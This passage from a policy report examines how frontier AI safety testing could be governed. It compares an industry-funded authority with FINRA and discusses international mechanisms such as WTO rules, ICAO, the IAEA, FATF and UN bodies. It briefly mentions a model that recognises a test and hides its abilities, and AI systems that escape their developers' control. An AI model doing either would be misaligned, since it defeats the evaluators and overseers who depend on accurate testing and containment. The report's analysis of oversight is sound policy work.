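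The worry about independence comes from the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold bonds paid credit-rating agencies to judge how safe the bonds were. An agency that gave a poor rating could lose the customer to a more generous competitor, and many bonds with top ratings turned out to be nearly worthless. An AI company that pays for its own safety test similarly tempts the tester to be lenient.

FINRA's majority of public governors is one protection, but Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn of "composition drift", in which those governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest. A professor might join the board with no ties to the industry and later accept research funding from a developer, and the board would still look independent on paper.

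FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, so each one is about 0.03% of the membership. An AI authority funded equally by three companies would lose a third of its budget if one left, and its staff would know that when they wrote a critical report. Setting the fee by law would help only if the companies couldn't leave to avoid paying it.

An industry-funded AI authority would face national security risks that FINRA has never had to manage. A report on how a model designs a pathogen could help someone kill people, and early access to every leading company's models would make the authority an obvious target for foreign spies. Without any involvement from intelligence agencies, it might miss threats that only they would recognise, but if they took control of it, the public might learn very little about its findings. A private authority would have to find a way to share its most dangerous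 findings with the government without becoming part of it.

The authority would have difficulty establishing its legitimacy both abroad and at home. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. At home, the public is concerned about jobs and privacy, and the authority wouldn't test for harm to either.

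Hassabis recognises part of this problem. He thinks questions about the values and economy of a world with very advanced AI "should not be left to technologists alone". His board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives, and TechCentral adds seats for industry and government, but neither mentions seats for workers or other affected groups. He seems to regard testing as a technical matter that comes before the social questions, yet deciding which dangers to test for and where to set the passing mark already involves values.

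The fourth problem is that evaluators see only what developers allow. They typically work under a non-disclosure agreement and negotiate access again for each release. A developer that disliked an evaluator's last report could offer it less time with the next model, or none. Most people who can run these tests well work for AI companies. An authority might borrow them, as the nuclear industry's inspection institute borrows staff from operators, but it would have to keep engineers from reviewing direct competitors or their own former teams.

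Measurement may be the hardest of the five, because money and good intentions can't solve it. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Once most models get nearly full marks on a benchmark, it is no longer useful for comparing them. Testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are. A certificate can go out of date as soon as the developer changes the model. Hassabis's quarterly updates would help with benchmarks that have become too easy, but not with a model that recognises a test and hides its abilities.

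### Would separating the three jobs help?

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose splitting the work into three functions with separate structures and finances. One organisation would write the specifications for what "safe" and "tested" require. Another would build the shared equipment for running tests. The third function would be evaluation.

One proposal would allow only money from outside the industry to pay for test specifications. Companies could still pay for the equipment, perhaps through the consortium MLCommons. A developer would then pay for the computers that run a test for biological weapons risk, but wouldn't pay the people who decide what counts as failing it.

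For example, the specification might require a model to refuse at least 99.9% of requests for help with a pathogen. Engineers at the shared facility would build a secure system for sending the requests and recording the answers. The evaluators would run the test and report the result. If a company wanted the requirement lowered to 99%, it couldn't force the change by threatening to withdraw funding from the people who set the requirement.

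This sensible arrangement deals with the conflict that most resembles the credit-rating problem, but neutral funding may be hard to find. Several large donors to AI safety made their fortunes in technology, and some hold shares in AI companies. Public money would be more independent of the developers, but the administration didn't even back a federally supervised body that the industry had offered to fund.

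Companies could also influence the specifications through the shared facility's equipment. If the facility can run only short tests with text, the people writing the specifications may hesitate to require month-long tests of agents. Separation also doesn't give the evaluators a right to see anything. They would still need a law, or contracts that a developer couldn't cancel after a bad result.

### Which parts of FINRA are missing?

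The table compares FINRA with Hassabis's proposal and the three companies' reported plan.

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The three companies' reported plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers | Voluntary, then a condition of the US market | No known legal duty to join |
| Government supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | More public than industry governors | A majority of independent members | Not announced |
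| Funding | Fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly from industry | Not announced |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Exclusion from the US market in the second stage | Not announced |
| Appeal to a public body | SEC, then the courts | Not described | None announced |

The plan may look better once the companies publish a charter. They could choose an independent board, promise to publish test results and put up bonds they would lose if they broke the rules. These would improve on the White House Accord. A contract could also let the authority fine its members, at least while they remained members.

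Companies can't create compulsory membership or a public supervisor by agreeing among themselves. Without compulsory membership, a developer can avoid the rules by staying out. Meta and xAI weren't among the planners named in September. If a rival outside the authority skipped the 30-day review and gained customers, members would be under pressure to shorten it.

TechCentral reports that Hassabis expects companies to welcome the "frontier" label as a mark of prestige. Customers might prefer a developer that had passed the tests, and a bank that wants a secure model might well insist on the label. But prestige is a poor substitute for FINRA's power to expel members, since a developer without the label could still sell its models to customers who don't require it.

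Federal legislation could make compliance compulsory. ARI considers mandatory and enforceable standards a minimum for any federal framework, and a draft bill in Congress would require large frontier developers to use a licensed independent verification organisation twice a year. The Cato Institute sees the Accord as similar to some proposals in Congress, except that the Accord would still let companies choose auditors without a government licence. Licensing could keep out auditors who tell every client what it wants to hear, but this would depend on how strict the government was willing to be.

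Congress would also have to have a public agency supervise any private authority that could keep a model off the market. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the case, reasoning that a private body probably can't lawfully use that much power without government supervision. The same reasoning would make it difficult for the three companies to reach the second stage of Hassabis's proposal on their own. They can start the authority without the federal government, but they would need a law before it could block a developer that refused to join.

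## Can common standards bind developers in every country?

Congress could require every American developer to pass the same tests before releasing a model, but its law wouldn't reach a company that trains models in Shenzhen or Abu Dhabi. That hardly matters for most products, since a government can protect its own people from a faulty kettle by banning it. But a pathogen engineered with a model's help, or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control, could kill people even in countries that had banned the model.

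### Why national rules leave a gap

Suppose again that five developers each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing an irreversible disaster, for a combined risk of about 5 in 1,000. Four of them come under strict common standards that cut their risk to one in 100,000 each. The fifth works in a country without such rules. The combined annual risk is now about

4 × 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00104

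The agreement has removed almost four fifths of the risk, which is well worth having, but 96% of what remains comes from the fifth developer, which is outside the agreement. If customers and investors moved to that developer because it was faster, and its own risk rose to 5 in 1,000, the total risk would be slightly higher than before the agreement.

Countries have less reason to adopt standards first if they expect to fall behind others by doing so. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement saying that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that one country probably can't check compliance by itself,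 because the supply chain for AI hardware is global.

### What trade law can do

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules already give some standards legal weight across borders. Under the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that regulates a product must base its rules on relevant international standards unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. If a safety rule follows an international standard, WTO panels presume it doesn't restrict trade unnecessarily.

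A government that required tests from an ISO standard on frontier AI would be safer from a trade complaint than one that invented its own tests. The precedent is a dispute over sardines. The European Union let shops use that name for only one species, found mainly in European waters. Peru complained that an international food standard allowed the name for related species if the label also gave, for example, their origin. The WTO ruled for Peru in 2002, and the EU changed its rule.

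But these rules only affect governments that choose to regulate, so a country with no law on frontier AI doesn't break them. The agreement also covers only goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, for which the WTO has looser rules. The agreement's broad exceptions help lax governments, but they also let cautious ones demand more than a weak international standard does.

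To count as international under WTO rules, a standard also has to come from a body that countries can join without an invitation. The WTO's Appellate Body decided this in 2012, in a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna. Standards from a small group of AI powers, or from the authority that three American companies are planning, would probably fail this test.

WTO rules are weakly enforced even where they apply. Another government has to complain, and if it wins, it may eventually get permission to impose retaliatory tariffs. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases, so a government that loses can often block the ruling by appealing.

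### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a stronger link between standards and trade. An international organisation would set minimum standards for how countries regulate AI and certify the countries that met them. Certified countries would refuse imports containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips. A company in an uncertified country would then have a reason to ask its government for regulation.

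In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets safety standards and audits national regulators. The US also checks foreign regulators itself. In 2021 it decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of ICAO standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the US. This put pressure on Mexico's government to supervise its airlines properly, although no one had claimed that a particular Mexican aircraft was unsafe. The US lifted the restriction in 2023, after Mexico had made changes.

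The weakness is that a good regulator can still miss a dangerous product. The US would easily have passed an audit of its aviation regulator in 2017, the year that regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX. Customs officers would also struggle to identify imports that relied on uncertified AI. A country could block access to a foreign chatbot, but its customs officers couldn't tell by looking at a car whether engineers had used an uncertified model to design its brakes.

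Countries would also have to agree on which models the rules cover. Most proposals set a threshold based on the number of calculations used to train a model. Scholefield and colleagues report that Trager and colleagues suggest 10²⁴ calculations, while other proposals for international agreements range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of GCSP, a Geneva security institute, favours 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, near the level that South Korea uses as a reference. That range would exempt a model trained with 50 times as many calculations as Trager and colleagues' threshold.

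Any fixed number would also go out of date. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a given level falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a dangerous model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $10 million in four years, and companies in many more countries could afford it.

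### Models from nuclear energy and financial crime

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, suggest an organisation that would set standards for advanced AI, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. Its members could be governments alone, or governments together with companies and civil society. Besides ICAO, their models are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

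The IAEA has the most intrusive inspections. Its inspectors measure nuclear material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with what a country has declared. In 1992 they found that North Korea's declaration didn't match their measurements. The IAEA reported this to the UN Security Council, but inspectors depend on other countries to act on their warnings, and North Korea eventually left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

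Large data centres and advanced chips might be as easy to track as uranium, because only a few countries make the chips. Ho and colleagues think automated monitoring could check large training runs without revealing a developer's secrets. Such monitoring would be much better at showing that a company had understated a model's size than at showing whether the model was safe.

The IAEA is a poor precedent in one important respect, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require its five recognised nuclear powers to open their weapons programmes to inspectors. A similar exemption for the US and China would leave out most frontier AI developers. But a treaty without any inspections can be worth very little. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a large secret biological weapons programme.

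The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has about 40 members, whose experts review one another's laws and enforcement. It publishes lists of countries with serious weaknesses, and banks elsewhere treat payments from those countries with suspicion. Ho and colleagues note that many non-members adopt FATF's standards because they consider it in their interest. But some governments have used its rules on terrorist financing to justify restricting charities, which had no vote on those rules.

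| Mechanism | Who checks | What a defector may lose | Place of civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTO rules on standards | Nobody, until another government complains | Trade, through retaliatory tariffs | Can send written arguments but can't bring a case |
| Jurisdictional certification (proposed) | An international body that audits regulators | Exports containing AI, and access to chips | Depends on the founding agreement |
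| Civil aviation (ICAO) | ICAO and some national governments | Air routes | Observers at some meetings |
| Nuclear energy (IAEA) | International inspectors | Trade and finance, if the Security Council imposes sanctions | Observers at some meetings |
| Financial crime (FATF) | Experts from other members | Easy access to foreign banks | Consultation |
| Market access in middle powers | National regulators and outside auditors | Sales in those countries | National consultations, courts and elections |

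### Could middle powers use their markets?

Countries without a leading AI company can still regulate what is sold to their customers. A group of them could agree to ban the sale of any frontier model that hasn't passed common tests and an independent audit. They wouldn't need permission from the US or China, and each could enforce the ban through its existing regulators and courts. The EU's AI Act already imposes some requirements of this kind.

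Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year, $10 billion of it in these countries. It would rather spend $200 million on tests and audits than lose those sales. But if these countries told it to abandon a new model expected to bring in another $40 billion a year, it would lose less by leaving their markets. The threat of losing market access is therefore a good way to get developers to accept tests and audits, but a weak way to make them stop a project.

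It also has no effect on a model that the developer uses only internally, and the developer's home government might retaliate with tariffs. Middle powers have one other source of pressure, since some of them supply essential equipment. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Withholding those machines would hurt careful developers too.

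### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, not as representatives of governments or employers. They assess the evidence but don't make rules.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026 and a brief on the Hugging Face attack on 21 September. Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, a Singaporean news report, says the panel found that traditional safeguards were failing, though it didn't predict a severe loss of control. The panel recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power. It said developers should limit the tools an agent can use, record and monitor what it does, and be able to cut it off.

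UN Secretary-General Guterres has invited outside experts, including staff of AI companies and safety institutes, to contribute to the panel's work (Elbalad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*). One member of the panel already works at Google DeepMind. These experts know how the systems work, but the panel will need to disclose their interests for governments to trust what it says about their employers.

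The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Participants can speak and submit ideas, as Citizens' Track on AI did with its recommendations. But the Dialogue can't bind a developer or a government.

On 23 September, the AI company executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council alongside Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the panel. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

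### What 21 countries and 400 scientists asked for

The leaders of Finland and Norway organised a joint statement that week, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also calls on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

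Representatives of 20 countries and the European Commission had signed the call by 21 September, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the US, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. They didn't say what they would do if a company refused to be tested, and the word "explore" doesn't commit them to creating anything.

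Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the US rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had recently discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. In a Politico interview relayed by enikos.gr's *AI*, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, said he preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave this open so that nobody would reject the idea just because it involved the UN.

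On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter with a narrower and more demanding proposal, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want an international body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a registry of serious security incidents, with the registry eventually made public. Developers would at first keep such models physically disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight.

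Unlike a test just before release, this would cover dangerous work inside a company. It is also much easier for an inspector to verify that a computer has no outside connection than that a model has no hidden abilities. Isolation wouldn't be enough for a model that developers later connect to the internet for customers. The scientists' proposed body would also still need governments to give it access.

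Some dispute the need for a new body. Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission said the AI Act was sufficient for the risks from rogue systems. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, didn't sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. He may be right about the cause, but common containment standards are also a sensible response to such failures.

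### China's frameworks and talks with the US

An agreement that leaves out China would have a large gap, but Chinese organisations are working on many of the same problems. The GCSP article reports that the framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems. Another framework, from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, calls for tests of extreme risks before release. Neither framework is law, but they give Chinese and Western experts something specific to compare.

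The article also finds broad international concern about cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation and systems that escape control. The EU's Code of Practice lists almost the same four dangers. A shared list is useful, but it doesn't settle how to test for these dangers or how much risk is acceptable.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed arrangements in 24 countries up to August. A Chinese researcher and a British-based researcher led the work, with contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, the British Standards Institution and the European non-profit SaferAI. Most countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker on testing and verification. At most seven countries (fewer than 30%) had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment relied on public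 information, so it could have missed confidential arrangements.

Senior US and Chinese officials met on 20 September and promised further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. After Trump met Xi Jinping that week, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Axios reported. Such a channel might let one government tell the other that an attack came from an escaped model and not from its own army. But it doesn't set a standard, and companies and the public have no known role in it.

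### Many countries or a few?

A worldwide body has the better claim to legitimacy because everyone would bear the risk, but it would also be slow. According to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, signatories of a September 2025 open letter wanted international limits within about a year. A year later, the 21 countries were asking UN members to explore an institution. In *Statement*, a Future of Life Institute response, Aguirre (2026) welcomed such calls but said the urgency required practical solutions.

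Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on. He argued in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that the EU and the US could already enforce their laws, including those against hacking, and hold developers liable. Governments can do that while they negotiate, but enforcement in Europe and the US wouldn't reach developers elsewhere, and punishment would come too late if the harm were irreversible.

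Ho and colleagues suggest that smaller groups of frontier AI states may have to deal with urgent risks first. They say such a club can make decisions more easily but may find it harder to recruit other countries later. Norway's prime minister hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the issue. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway have since announced closer cooperation on AI security and international governance.

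Most of these small groups have the wrong members for the hardest task. Middle powers can act without the US and China, but they need those two countries' consent to inspect the leading laboratories. The US and China together could bind most frontier developers, but they might agree on a level of risk that suits them as rivals and impose it on everyone else.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how a small agreement can grow. Two dozen countries and the European Community signed it at first, and every UN member eventually joined. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later paid poorer countries to switch to substitutes. AI is a harder case because the chemical companies could sell substitutes, whereas an AI developer that gives up a dangerous model may have nothing equally profitable to sell.

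An AI agreement could start the same way, with a few states that control chips and laboratories. It could set rules for others to join and, from the beginning, give seats to countries and civil society groups that control neither. Money for testing would give poorer countries a reason to take part. The founders would have to give newcomers a real chance to change the standards, not just ask them to obey.

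Incident reporting is probably the best subject for a wide agreement now. Bengio, Altman, the 21 governments and the 400 scientists have all asked for it, and the Chinese-led review identified it as a common weakness. It is a small burden compared with a halt to training, and countries can share a warning without handing over a model. They would need a common definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one, and protection for details that could help an attacker.

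The next international AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027, could be a place to agree on common standards. Previous summits produced voluntary promises. In Seoul in 2024, for example, 16 companies from several countries, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks. An agreement to report incidents would go further if governments put it into national law, because a company that hid an incident could then face a penalty at home.
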